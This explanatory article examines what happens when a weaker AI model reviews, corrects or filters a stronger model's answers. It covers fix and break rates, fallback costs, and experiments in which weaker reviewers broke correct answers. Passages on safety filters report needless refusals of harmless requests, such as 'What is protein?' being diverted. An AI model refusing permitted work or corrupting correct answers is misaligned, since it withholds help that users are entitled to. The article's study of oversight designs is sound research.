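# Capability loss when a weaker model corrects or filters a stronger model's outputs

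## What does it mean for a weaker model to correct or filter a stronger one?

Many AI products run more than one language model on a single request. One model, the generator, writes an answer. A second model reads the request and the answer, and the user sees only what it lets through or writes instead. Developers add the second model to catch errors, block dangerous material, or both. It is often the less capable of the two, so the final answer depends on a model that would have done worse on the request alone.

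Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, compare the design with peer review, code review and second medical opinions, all of which seek an independent look at someone else's work. The comparison is imperfect because patients usually seek a second opinion from a doctor at least as experienced as the first, whereas here a small model reviews a large one's work.

Suppose a parent writes: "The bottle holds 100 ml of antibiotic and my daughter takes 5 ml twice a day. How long will it last?" The generator answers that two doses make 10 ml a day, so the bottle lasts ten days, and adds a reminder to shake the bottle because the drug settles. Whether the parent sees this answer depends on how the developer has set up the second model.

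### Reviewers, trained correctors and filters

A reviewer is a general-purpose model given a written instruction (a prompt) but no special training for the job. In Zhang and Shrestha's experiments, the reviewer receives a mathematical solution, a warning that it may be right or wrong, and instructions to keep it if it is correct, repair it if it is faulty, and return a complete solution either way. The reviewer therefore writes out the whole answer again even when it finds nothing to change. It may return the ten days intact, or miss the word "twice" and return twenty.

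Developers train a corrector on many pairs of original and improved answers until it can turn an original into an improved one. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes a version by Welleck and colleagues in which the generator only has to produce a reasonable first attempt, and a separate corrector learns to turn that attempt into a good answer, over several passes if necessary. In *Aligner* (2024), Ji, Chen and colleagues trained a small model to copy the sound parts of an answer and change the rest. A cautious corrector might keep the parent's ten days, add advice to ask a pharmacist, and leave out the multiplication or the reminder to shake.

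A filter is a classifier that reads a request or an answer and returns only a label or a score, which the surrounding system uses to pass or stop the text. Some filters check the request before the generator starts, while others check the answer as the generator writes it. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit checks a streamed reply in chunks of 200 tokens by default, according to *Exstill* (2026). A larger chunk either makes the user wait longer or lets more text reach the screen before the check.

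When a filter blocks something, the system can refuse or use a fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model that answers from scratch. Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, uses a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the replacement answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation pauses instead if the user has turned switching off.

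These designs can do different kinds of damage. A filter can withhold the figure of ten days but cannot change it to twenty, because every word it passes comes from the generator. For the same reason, it cannot correct a mistake. If the generator had written "twenty days", a filter for dangerous content would probably have let it through. Reviewers and correctors rewrite, so they can fix a wrong figure or replace a right one with a wrong one. They can introduce errors even on questions that both models answer correctly alone. Zhang and Shrestha list this harm separately because choosing between the two finished answers could not produce it. (A procedure that only makes such a choice is a selector.) Fallback falls between these cases. The filter adds no words of its own, but the replacement model does, and its errors reach the user.

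### Why the second model is often the weaker one

Cost is the plainest reason. Zhang and Shrestha estimate the computing cost of one call to a model as

c = N × (t_in + t_out),

where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), t_in the number of tokens it reads and t_out the number it writes. Take a question of 100 tokens, answers of 500 tokens and a generator with 72 billion parameters. Counting N in billions, the generator's call costs 72 × 600 = 43,200 units. A reviewer with 3 billion parameters reads the question and the answer and writes 500 tokens of its own, which comes to 3 × 1,100 = 3,300 units, an addition of under 8%. A reviewer as large as the generator would cost 79,200 units, nearly twice the price of the answer it checks, because it has to read that answer as well as write its own. A filter returns little more than a label, so it costs less than a reviewer of the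 same size.

Speed matters most for filters that have to check every request. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a filter in two sizes for this reason. The version with 0.8 billion parameters runs on all traffic, and the version with 4 billion can handle borderline cases, where a slower decision is tolerable. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI similarly uses small classifiers to select what a slower model, the Safety Reasoner, examines. The risk is that a case the small classifier misses never reaches the slower model, which might have caught it.

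Many firms that build on a large model have no access to its weights and use it through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text. They cannot retrain the generator, but they can add a corrector or filter after it. Ji and colleagues designed their corrector for this situation. It needs only the user's question and the generator's answer, and training it takes no more resources when the generator is larger. The owner of the weights can also use the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on its way to an answer, which a customer who sees only the text cannot. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe in Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, reads these activations and passes anything it flags to a second model that judges the text.

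The remaining reason is the hope that a weaker model can help with oversight. As models become more capable, people find it harder to check their work, and a small model whose behaviour people understand better might do some of the checking for them. This assumes that judging an answer takes less ability than producing one. Sometimes it does, as when multiplying prime factors together to check them is much easier than finding them. In other cases, checking an answer takes nearly the same knowledge as producing it. For example, a model has to know about a rare disease to notice that a diagnosis overlooks it.

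*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) tries a modest version of the idea. The weak model only comments on the strong model's attempts, and the strong model learns from those comments during training. The weak model doesn't supply the correct answer or a final judgment, and the strong model still writes every answer. Using the weaker model as a reviewer or corrector demands more of it, because the user gets the text it writes.

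### What "weaker" means

The capability gap is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the two models when each answers the same questions alone. Parameter count is a poor guide to this gap. In Zhang and Shrestha's measurements, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved 78.3% of the mathematics problems, while Mistral-Small-24B, six times as large, solved 65.4%. The larger model did better on knowledge questions, with 65.2% against 59.1%, and also led in programming and reasoning. If the Mistral model reviews the Qwen model's outputs, the reviewer is therefore the weaker model in mathematics but the stronger one in the other areas tested.

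The same model can also be the weaker or the stronger partner depending on its settings. Qwen3-8B solved 414 of 500 mathematics problems in its ordinary mode and 482 with "thinking" switched on, which lets it reason at length before it answers.

Nor does a lower score mean that the weaker model has nothing to add. Headroom is the share of questions that the weaker model gets right alone and the stronger one gets wrong. For the Qwen3-4B and Mistral-Small-24B pair in mathematics it was 5.4%. The gap hides this, because the gap is a net figure: Qwen3-4B alone solved about 18.3% of the problems that the larger model missed or got wrong, counted as a share of all problems, and 18.3 minus 5.4 gives the gap of 12.9 points. In general, if δ is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right and γ is the gap, the headroom is

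h = (δ − γ) / 2.

A selector that always chose correctly would gain exactly h over the stronger model. A model that rewrites answers could in principle gain more than h, because it might solve a question that both models got wrong when they worked separately.

The idea of a capability gap applies less well to filters, because a filter doesn't answer questions. A good filter separates harmful text from harmless text accurately. If the system falls back to another model, the capability gap between the generator and that model determines how much worse the user's answer is.

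### What users can lose

For the parent with the medicine bottle, the most obvious loss is that the second model changes a right answer, ten days, to a wrong one, twenty. Two rates describe a rewriting model's effect on accuracy. The fix rate is the share of the generator's wrong answers that the second model corrects, and the break rate is the share of the generator's right answers that it makes wrong. These rates have different denominators. If the generator gets 80 of 100 questions right, one corrected answer adds 5 percentage points to the fix rate, while one spoiled answer adds only 1.25 to the break rate.

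A rewrite can also keep the conclusion but remove useful detail around it. "Ten days" is a correct reply, but the parent can no longer follow the multiplication and isn't told to shake the bottle. Accuracy tests don't measure this loss. In Zhang and Shrestha's experiments, a program grades every answer, and for a mathematics problem it checks the final result, so a bare number scores as well as a full explanation.

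A needless refusal is the refusal or blocking of a harmless request. A filter that reacts to mentions of drugs and doses might block the parent's question. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a case in which asking "What is protein?" sent a user of Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a filter marks as harmful. A false negative is a harmful item that the filter misses. Making a given filter stricter usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Fallback reduces the harm of a false positive. The replacement model would probably give the same answer of ten days to a question as easy as the parent's, but on a hard question the user may get a much worse answer.

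A filter is meant to cause some capability loss. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) distinguishes clearly harmful biology requests from dual-use ones, which can serve good or bad ends. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic intentionally blocks both kinds of request to keep the model's full biology ability from anyone developing a weapon. The loss is unintended when it affects people whose requests pose no such danger, such as a patient who wants help with a lab result.

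Intended and unintended capability losses are hard to separate cleanly. Anthropic describes a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign but that the filter blocks anyway, out of caution. The company foresaw this loss and accepted it. "Unintended" can therefore only mean that blocking the particular request protected nobody, whether or not the developer expected the loss. A biologist designing a medicine is a harder case, because the request is legitimate and the block is deliberate. Evaluators who count that block as a needless refusal will estimate a larger unintended loss from the same filter than those who count it as protection.

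Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has the safeguards lifted in some areas, so any difference between them in those areas comes from the filters. A rewriting model can cause both intended and unintended loss in a single edit, for example by deleting a harmless explanation along with a dangerous step.

Researchers also measure accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Accuracy is the share of answers that match a known correct one. Helpfulness is how well a reply serves the person who asked, and harmlessness is whether it avoids contributing to harm. For open-ended replies, both usually require a human or model judge. Ji and colleagues score helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty separately, using different question sets for different purposes, such as HarmfulQA for safety and TruthfulQA for factual reliability. A gain on one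 measure is not evidence of a gain or loss on another. A flat refusal to the parent would be harmless but unhelpful, while a warm, well-organised reply of "twenty days" might please a judge who does not check the arithmetic.

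## When does a second model lower accuracy instead of raising it?

A second model that rewrites answers can raise or lower accuracy, depending on its fix rate, its break rate and the generator's initial accuracy.

### Fixes against breaks

Let a be the generator's accuracy, f the fix rate and b the break rate. The generator gets a share a of the questions right, and a(1 − b) stay right after the second model has rewritten them. It gets a share 1 − a wrong, of which the second model fixes (1 − a)f. Accuracy after correction is therefore

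a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f.

Correction hurts when ab exceeds (1 − a)f. Solving for b gives the highest break rate at which accuracy does not fall:

b* = f(1 − a) / a.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that this is exact accounting, not a model of behaviour. It holds for any set of questions whose answers have been graded by the same rule before and after correction. The table shows what follows if the second model always fixes 30% of the wrong answers it sees.

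| Generator's accuracy | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Of these, fixed | Highest break rate without a loss | Change in accuracy if the break rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 150 | 30% | +12.5 points |
| 70% | 300 | 90 | 12.9% | +5.5 points |
| 90% | 100 | 30 | 3.3% | −1.5 points |
| 99% | 10 | 3 | 0.3% | −4.7 points |

As the generator improves, there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to break. At 99% accuracy, breaking just three of 990 right answers cancels the second model's benefit. Fixing more errors at this level can't make up for breaking many right answers. Reitich notes that when the generator is 95% accurate, even a second model that fixed every error would lower accuracy if it broke more than one in 19 right answers.

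Correction lowers accuracy when the generator's accuracy is above f / (f + b), where f is the fraction of wrong answers the reviewer fixes and b is the fraction of correct answers it breaks. With a fix rate of 30% and a break rate of 5%, the threshold is about 86%. A developer could add such a reviewer to a generator with 70% accuracy and measure a gain, then upgrade to a generator with 90% accuracy and find that the same reviewer lowers it.

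If the second model repeatedly revised its own output at these rates, accuracy would settle at the same 86%, whether it started above or below that level. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) examines such repeated revision. Accuracy rose past the usual ceiling when the procedure stopped revising an answer as soon as it was correct, but that requires an answer key, which a deployed system doesn't have.

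Starting accuracy can outweigh large differences in the break rate. The same arithmetic applies when models revise their own answers, as Zhang (2026) had 29 models do in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, a separate project from Zhang and Shrestha's. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% accuracy on school mathematics problems, and Llama-3.1-70B started at 89.3% on yes-or-no reading questions. Each fixed 35% of its wrong answers. The 8B model broke 19.1% of its right answers and the 70B model only 5.4%, but because of their starting accuracies, the 8B model gained 25.5 points and the 70B model lost 1.1.

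Accuracy before and after revision is not enough to calculate how often a model fixes wrong answers and how often it breaks right ones. That requires a record of whether each answer was right before and after. Reitich takes a published result in which GPT-4 revised its own answers to 200 mathematics problems and fell from 191 right to 183. The model broke eight more answers than it fixed, but it could have made anywhere from no fixes and eight breaks to nine fixes and 17 breaks.

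A low break rate is not a good sign by itself, since a reviewer that returned every answer unchanged would have a break rate of zero but fix no errors. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem when experts, rather than a second model, correct the intermediate predictions of a model that reads breast ultrasound images. One training method reduced the harm from corrections, but in all 21 comparisons it reduced their benefit by more.

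The identity also gives a fix and a break equal weight, though their effects are often unequal. A parent who reads "twenty days" instead of "ten" because of a break may be harmed more than another parent is helped by the reverse change. Zhang accounts for this with a factor λ, the number of fixes needed to offset one break. The tolerable break rate then becomes f(1 − a) / (λa). If λ is 3, the 3.3% in the table drops to 1.1%.

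### The two rates are not constants

The table assumes a 30% fix rate for every generator, which is probably too high for the most accurate ones, because their remaining errors tend to be hard. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate model, at 94%, fixed only 16.7% of its own errors, while two weaker models fixed 26.8% and 29.1%. At 94% accuracy and a 16.7% fix rate, revision lowers accuracy if the break rate exceeds about 1.1%, compared with 1.9% at a 30% fix rate. However, each model in that comparison revised its own work, so the reviewer changed along with the generator.

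*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how one reviewer, Codex GPT-5.5, handled its own programs and those of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. Codex fixed 64% of its own faulty programs and broke 7% of its working ones, but with Claude's programs the rates were 30% and 12%. Putting the first pair of rates into the identity with Claude's accuracy of 91.4% predicts a slight drop, to about 90.3%, but the measured accuracy was 82.8%. The prediction overestimated how many of Claude's faulty programs Codex would fix and underestimated how many working ones it would break, although the 30% is a rough figure because Claude left only ten faulty programs to fix.

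A reviewer's effect on accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. Reitich estimated fix and break rates on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. When the new problems had the same mix of levels, the predictions were off by 0.8 points on average. When they all came from one level, the average error was 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it only to 3.8. A developer who tests a reviewer on easy questions can therefore badly misjudge its effect on accuracy in a product whose users ask harder ones.

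The wording of the prompt also changes the balance between fixes and breaks. Zhang gave 11 models the same reading questions and first answers, with five different instructions to revise. Average accuracy fell under all five, least under the neutral one, and more forceful instructions to switch answers added more breaks than fixes. The values of f and b therefore describe one reviewer with one prompt, working on one generator's answers to one kind of question. The identity is still useful for prediction, but only if the rates are measured under conditions close to those of the product.

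### Better than what?

The comparison so far has been between the final answer's accuracy and the generator's own. Zhang and Shrestha call the difference the gain over the generator. They add a second measure, the gain over the stronger model alone, which is the final answer's accuracy minus that of whichever model does better unaided.

The two can point in opposite directions. When Qwen3-8B reviews the weaker Llama-3.1-8B in mathematics, accuracy rises by 33.2 points over Llama's own. Qwen3-8B answering alone would have scored another 6.4 points higher, with one call instead of two. The capability gap between these models is 39.6 points, and the figures fit together because, whenever the stronger model reviews,

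gain over the generator = capability gap + gain over the stronger model,

or here 33.2 = 39.6 − 6.4. Zhang and Shrestha attribute such a gain to capability transfer, meaning that the reviewer supplies answers it could have given by itself. They speak of verification only when the pair beats both of its members.

When a weaker model reviews a stronger model's outputs, the generator is also the best single model available. Any drop below the generator's accuracy therefore means the pair does worse than the stronger model alone, and the gap between the models can't inflate the result. Comparing accuracy before and after review is the right test in this case.

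The gain from a second model has to be measured against the stronger model's score alone. In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% of 500 arithmetic problems alone and Mistral solved 34.6%. Mistral then tried the problems again with Llama's worked solutions and reached 85.2%. That is 50.6 points above Mistral's own score, but only 1.4 points, or seven problems, above Llama's. A developer who already has Llama would gain 1.4 points at most, and a margin of seven problems might disappear on a new set of questions.

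### How much there is to gain

Headroom, the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right, limits one kind of improvement. Suppose the stronger model gets 80 of 100 questions right, the weaker one gets 70, and on 20 questions exactly one of them is right. If only the stronger model is right on x questions and only the weaker one on h, then x + h = 20 and x − h = 10, so x = 15 and h = 5. The general formula is h = (δ − γ) / 2, where δ is the disagreement (20 points here) and γ is the accuracy gap (10 points here).

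A selector's choice affects accuracy only when exactly one of the two answers is right. On the 15 questions that only the stronger model got right, the selector can at best match the stronger model. It can improve on the stronger model's score of 80 only through the five questions that the weaker model alone got right, so no rule for choosing between the two answers can score above 85.

Headroom also limits the rates in the identity. A selector that starts from the stronger model's answers can fix at most h / (1 − a) of the errors, and it loses accuracy if it breaks more than h / a of the right answers. In Zhang and Shrestha's knowledge questions, Mistral-Small-24B scored 65.2% and Qwen3-8B 63.9%, with headroom of 10.3%. Perfect selection would fix about 30% of Mistral's errors, and breaking almost 16% of its right answers would cancel that gain. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B scored 80.6% and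 Llama-3.1-8B 40.9%, with headroom of 1.2%. Perfect selection would fix only about 6% of Qwen's errors, and breaking 1.5% of its right answers would cancel the gain.

A reviewer that writes its own answer isn't bound by this ceiling, but weaker reviewers gained nothing by doing so in Zhang and Shrestha's experiments. On 1.4% of questions, they gave a correct answer when both models had been wrong alone, but on 1.9% they gave a wrong answer when both had been correct.

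### The cost of a fallback

A filter with a fallback leaves most answers alone, so its effect on accuracy calls for a different calculation. Let p be the share of requests that the filter diverts to the weaker model. On those requests, let the stronger model's accuracy be s and the weaker model's w. The requests that pass get the same answer as before and drop out of the comparison. What remains is

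average loss = p(s − w).

Both accuracies refer to the diverted requests only. Developers usually know the capability gap over all requests from standard tests, but s − w may differ from it because a filter doesn't divert a random sample. The difference s − w may be far larger than the overall gap if the filter mostly stops advanced questions in one science, or close to zero if it mostly stops questions like "What is protein?", which almost any model can answer.

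Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, 300 of them about biology, and its filter diverts 200 of the 10,000 to a fallback model. On the diverted biology requests, the stronger model would have been right 80% of the time, and the fallback model is right 40% of the time. On the other diverted requests, the stronger model would have been right 90% of the time, and the fallback model is right 85% of the time.

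| Field (invented numbers) | Requests | Diverted | Right answers lost | Loss across the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 300 | 180 | 72 | 24 points |
| Everything else | 9,700 | 20 | 1 | 0.01 points |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 73 | 0.73 points |

If the two models were 10 points apart in accuracy over all requests, a developer might multiply that gap by the 2% of requests that the filter diverts and expect a loss of 0.2 points. The true average loss is more than three times as large, but still small enough to overlook in a routine test. Accuracy falls by 24 points for biologists overall and by 40 points for those whose requests the filter diverts.

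If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, a plain refusal is the special case in which w is zero. Refusing the same 200 requests would lose 162 right answers, compared with a net loss of 73 when the fallback answers them. The fallback gets 89 right, 72 of them in biology, where it still gets 60% of the diverted requests wrong.

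## What happens when a weaker model reviews a stronger model's answers?

In controlled tests, a weaker reviewer lowers accuracy more often than it raises it, and the loss tends to grow with the capability gap. Two experiments from 2026 measured this most clearly because they graded both the generator's answer and the reviewer's final answer to the same questions. Zhang and Shrestha tested 48 pairs of openly available models on four kinds of task and found that a weaker reviewer lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average. Xiang and colleagues tested one pair of commercial models on programming problems, and the weaker reviewer lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. Accuracy rose for a minority of pairs, most of them closely matched in capability.

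### Forty-eight pairs of open models

Zhang and Shrestha used 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The questions were 2,500 mathematics problems, 2,500 multiple-choice knowledge questions, 832 Python programming tasks and 901 reasoning questions, which mixed reading passages, formal logic and graduate-level science. They graded all answers automatically, using tests for the code.

In each of the four domains, the researchers sorted the models into strong, middle and weak groups. For each combination of groups, they generally took the pair with the most headroom and the pair with the least. This gave 12 pairs per domain, with capability gaps from 0.5 to 39.6 points. Because they chose the pairs to cover a wide range, the average describes this set and not the pairs that developers typically use. The largest model appears in only one pair because reviewing with it takes two high-end graphics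 processors. No weaker reviewer had more than 24 billion parameters.

In every pair, each model reviewed the other's answers, for a total of 96 review directions. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each had one fixed answer per question. They did not use the longer "thinking" mode that some of them offer. If a reviewer's reply contained no readable answer, the generator's answer stood, so a reviewer could not lose points merely for formatting its reply badly.

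When the weaker model reviewed the answers, performance was lower than the generator's alone in 22 of the 48 directions, higher in eight, and not clearly different in 18. A direction counts as lower or higher only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change is below or above zero. If review had no effect, chance would produce about one lower and one higher result, so there are too many of both to be explained by chance.

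When the stronger model was the reviewer, accuracy rose above the generator's in 42 of 48 pairings, and the average gain over all 48 was 7.6 points. But only one of those pairings did better than the reviewer alone, and on average the result was 3.1 points below what the reviewer scored without seeing the other answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different procedure, in which a second model can overrule the majority among several answers from the first. Stronger second models improved an 8-billion-parameter model's results at some settings, but the combination still scored below the second model alone.

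### Where the 1.6 points went

Zhang and Shrestha also recorded whether each model was right on its own and whether the final answer was right. These results give the fix and break rates for weaker reviewers, though the last digit of each rate is approximate because the underlying shares are rounded.

| Domain | Generator alone | Fix rate | Break rate | Highest break rate without a loss | Change in points |
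|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 70.6% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 1.8% | −1.3 |
| Knowledge | 61.4% | 10.4% | 6.4% | 6.5% | +0.1 |
| Programming | 40.7% | 4.2% | 16.0% | 6.1% | −4.0 |
| Reasoning | 69.4% | 11.1% | 6.5% | 4.9% | −1.1 |
| All four, equally weighted | 60.5% | 7.1% | 7.3% | 4.6% | −1.6 |

Across the four domains combined, the weaker reviewers fixed wrong answers and broke right ones at nearly the same rate. They still lowered accuracy because the generators were right about 60% of the time, so there were more right answers to break than wrong ones to fix. Accuracy fell in mathematics even though the fix rate there was slightly higher than the break rate.

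Programming is an exception to this pattern. The generators solved only 41% of the tasks, so reviewers had plenty of faulty programs to repair, but they repaired very few and broke about one working program in six. If they had matched the 11.1% fix rate from the reasoning questions, the fixes would have roughly cancelled the breaks. Accuracy fell most when Llama-3.2-3B reviewed Qwen3-8B, dropping 12.0 points from 42.4% to about 30%, a net loss of more than a quarter of the programs that Qwen3-8B got right alone.

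Reviewers sometimes broke right answers even on questions they had solved alone. Over all domains, they broke right answers on 4.4% of the questions, including 1.9% that both models had solved alone. Reviewers also failed to correct most of the generator's errors on questions that only the weaker model had solved alone. These questions made up 7.5% of the total, and the final answer was right on fewer than a fifth of them (1.4% of the total).

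### The effect of the gap

Distance between the models made losses more common.

| Capability gap | Directions | Lower | Higher | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 8 points | 26 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| 8 points or more | 22 | 15 | 1 | 6 |

When the gap was 14 points or more, 10 of 13 directions ended lower, compared with 12 of the 35 closer pairs. Zhang and Shrestha fitted a straight line with a separate starting level for each domain, and found that each additional 10 points of gap went with a further loss of 1.5 points. The 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 2.5, so larger gaps fairly clearly go with larger losses, though the rate is uncertain.

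The line doesn't prove that the gap itself causes the loss, either. Pairs with a larger gap also have less headroom, and the two are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate with this data. With headroom held fixed, the estimated loss per 10 points of gap fell to 1.0, and its interval just reached zero.

A reviewer that is equally careful with every generator does more damage when the generator is far ahead, because there are more questions that the generator gets right and the reviewer, answering alone, would get wrong. Such questions made up 30% of the total when the models were at least 14 points apart, compared with 14% when they were closer. The final answer stayed right on 87% of these questions in the distant pairs and 84% in the closer ones. Review therefore lost the right answer on about 3.9% of all questions in the distant pairs, compared with about 2.2% in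 the closer ones.

The average loss doesn't depend on any one model. Leaving out each of the 12 models in turn gave mean losses between 1.1 and 1.9 points. Treating the pairs as a sample rather than a fixed set widened the interval around the 1.6-point loss to 0.8–2.4 points.

### Close pairs that gained

Among pairs less than 8 points apart, a weaker reviewer improved results in seven and worsened them in seven. All seven gains came in mathematics and knowledge, which had only 11 of these close pairs, so a weaker reviewer helped more often than not in those two domains when the models were close.

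The programming results show the opposite. Accuracy fell in eight of the 12 directions, but only four of the pairs were 8 or more points apart, so at least four close pairs must have lost accuracy. No programming or reasoning pair gained accuracy, but each domain had fewer than 1,000 questions, so a one-point gain could easily have gone undetected.

In one case, review by a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved Qwen3-4B's results on knowledge questions. Alone, Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.9% and Qwen3-4B scored 59.1%. On a subset of 500 questions, review raised Qwen3-4B's score by 2.0 points, or ten more correct answers.

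Headroom did not reliably predict which close pairs would improve. It averaged 8.7 points in pairs that improved and 7.4 in pairs that got worse. Both groups also adopted the reviewer's own right answers at similar rates, 23% and 25%. They differed much more in how often they kept answers that only the generator had got right. Pairs that improved kept 92% of these, while pairs that got worse kept 72%. A reviewer from a close pair helps if it leaves right answers alone, and the only way for a developer to find out whether it does is to test that pair on questions with known answers.

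### Other prompts and longer reasoning

The instruction to keep a correct solution might have affected these results, so Zhang and Shrestha tried a second prompt in four directions. They dropped that instruction and told the reviewer to solve the question and commit to an answer before considering the generator's. In the two directions with a weaker reviewer, the gain over the stronger model rose from 0.6 to 1.0 points and from 2.0 to 2.2. The new prompt made little difference there, but Zhang and Shrestha didn't test it with a weaker reviewer that had lowered accuracy, so the results don't show whether better wording would prevent such a loss.

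Reviewing answers does not necessarily reduce accuracy. When four of the models reviewed their own answers to 500 questions with the original review prompt, each model's number of correct answers changed by at most five. Qwen3-8B, for example, went from 414 to 416 correct answers in mathematics.

The runs with thinking switched on are harder to interpret because the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, was the stronger one in them. It solved 96% of the problems alone with thinking on, while Qwen3-32B had written its answers with thinking off. Qwen3-8B scored 3.0 points lower when it reviewed those answers than when it worked alone.

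When Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B reviewed one another with thinking enabled, every combination scored within one point of its stronger model. Each model alone solved between 96% and 98% of the problems, so there was little gap between them and little to fix. These experiments don't cover a reasoning reviewer that is much weaker than its generator on hard questions, which would be the most important case for current products.

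### Claude and GPT-5.5 as programmers

Much more capable models can also break good answers. Xiang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. The problems appeared after both models' training data ended, so neither model could have memorised the solutions. Each program passed or failed based on a hidden set of tests.

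Each reviewer read the problem and the draft once, then returned a complete program without being able to run any code. Both models used a high reasoning setting, unlike most of the smaller open models. Both also reviewed their own drafts, which shows how much a second pass can achieve without a second model.

| Writer | Reviewer | Pass rate before and after | Faulty programs fixed | Working programs broken | Highest break rate without a loss |
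|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% → 82.8% | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12.3%) | 2.8% |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% → 91.4% | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (2.8%) | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% → 89.7% | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6.0%) | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% → 84.5% | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7.2%) | 25.3% |

GPT-5.5 broke Claude's working programs at more than four times the rate that its repairs could offset. Even if it had fixed all ten of Claude's failures, the 13 breaks would have left 103 passing programs, three fewer than Claude produced alone. When Claude reviewed its own programs, it fixed as many failures as GPT-5.5 did, so the two reviewers' results differed only in how many working programs each broke.

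In the reverse order, Claude repaired most of GPT-5.5's 33 faulty programs. It broke five working programs, and would have had to break 26 to erase the pair's gain. The final score of 89.7% was still slightly below Claude's own 91.4%, so a team with access to both models would have done at least as well on these problems by asking Claude alone.

### How secure is the coding result?

GPT-5.5's solo score may understate what it can do. When it reread its own drafts, its passing programs rose from 83 to 98, and its gap with Claude shrank from 19.8 points to 6.9. It also spent less time on its first attempts, 38.5 seconds per problem against Claude's 86.2. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude may check more of its work before it answers, which would leave fewer errors to find in a second pass.

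Some of the apparent programming errors were also trivial. In one of the 26 fixes, Claude only removed formatting marks so that the grader could read GPT-5.5's program. Xiang and colleagues inspected representative cases but didn't sort all 26, so the number of such fixes is unknown. Each one overstates Claude's usefulness as a reviewer and understates GPT-5.5's programming ability.

The loss from GPT-5.5's reviewing is more surprising if the two models are closer in ability than their solo scores imply. GPT-5.5 ended with 98 passing programs when it reviewed its own drafts, 72% of which were correct, but with 96 when it reviewed Claude's, 91% of which were correct.

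The evidence for the drop from 91.4% to 82.8% is modest. After correction for the number of comparisons, the p-value is 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and one fewer broken program would have put it above the threshold. The evidence for the gain in the other order is much stronger, with a corrected p-value of 0.001.

The final programs from the two orders scored 82.8% and 89.7%, but the difference isn't significant (p = 0.14 after correction). The 116 problems are too few to show which order is better. This doesn't contradict the separate finding that GPT-5.5's review made Claude's programs worse, because that finding compares the same drafts before and after review.

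The prompt may have encouraged needless changes. The reviewer had to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs, and had to write out a program every time instead of first deciding whether to intervene. Xiang and colleagues think the lack of a separate decision may be one reason for the many breaks. The same prompt did much less damage when Claude was the reviewer, so it can't be the whole explanation.

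*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) later reported a similar result for a strong model reviewing its own work: Claude Opus 4.8 solved 33 of 44 software tasks before an ordinary review pass and 32 after it. The one-task difference is noise, but there's no sign of a gain that a weaker reviewer might have been expected to produce too.

### Reviewers with tests to run

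The reviewers in both main experiments had to judge code by reading it, whereas a human programmer can run code they doubt. Being unable to run the code probably made the reviewers worse at finding errors and may have made them worse at recognising sound code.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) let reviewers write and run their own tests. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 each examined 90 patches (proposed code changes) for Django, a framework for building websites. Various coding agents had written the patches, and all 90 had passed a standard set of tests. Stricter tests, followed by a check of every label, marked 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewers returned only a verdict, so they could block a good patch but not alter it.

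Across three reviewing models and three levels of effort, the reviewers rejected correct patches in only 27 of 315 reviews (8.6%), but accepted faulty patches in 290 of 495 (59%). At high effort, Opus, the largest model, accepted 45% of the faulty patches and Haiku, the smallest, accepted 51%. At low effort, the figures were 67% and 78%. Raising the effort from low to high therefore reduced these errors more than replacing Haiku with Opus did.

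Even a low rate of false alarms adds up when most patches are good. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six patches that pass the standard Django tests are wrong. At the average rates above, a reviewer checking 100 such patches would catch about seven wrong ones and block about seven good ones. The value of the review would then depend on how much harm a false alarm does. If a person looks at each rejected patch, a false alarm takes some of that person's time.

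These figures don't directly measure how well a weaker model reviews a stronger one, because the patches came from many agents of differing ability. Also, for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the original problem report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so some of the reviewers' apparent mistakes may have been reasonable judgments.

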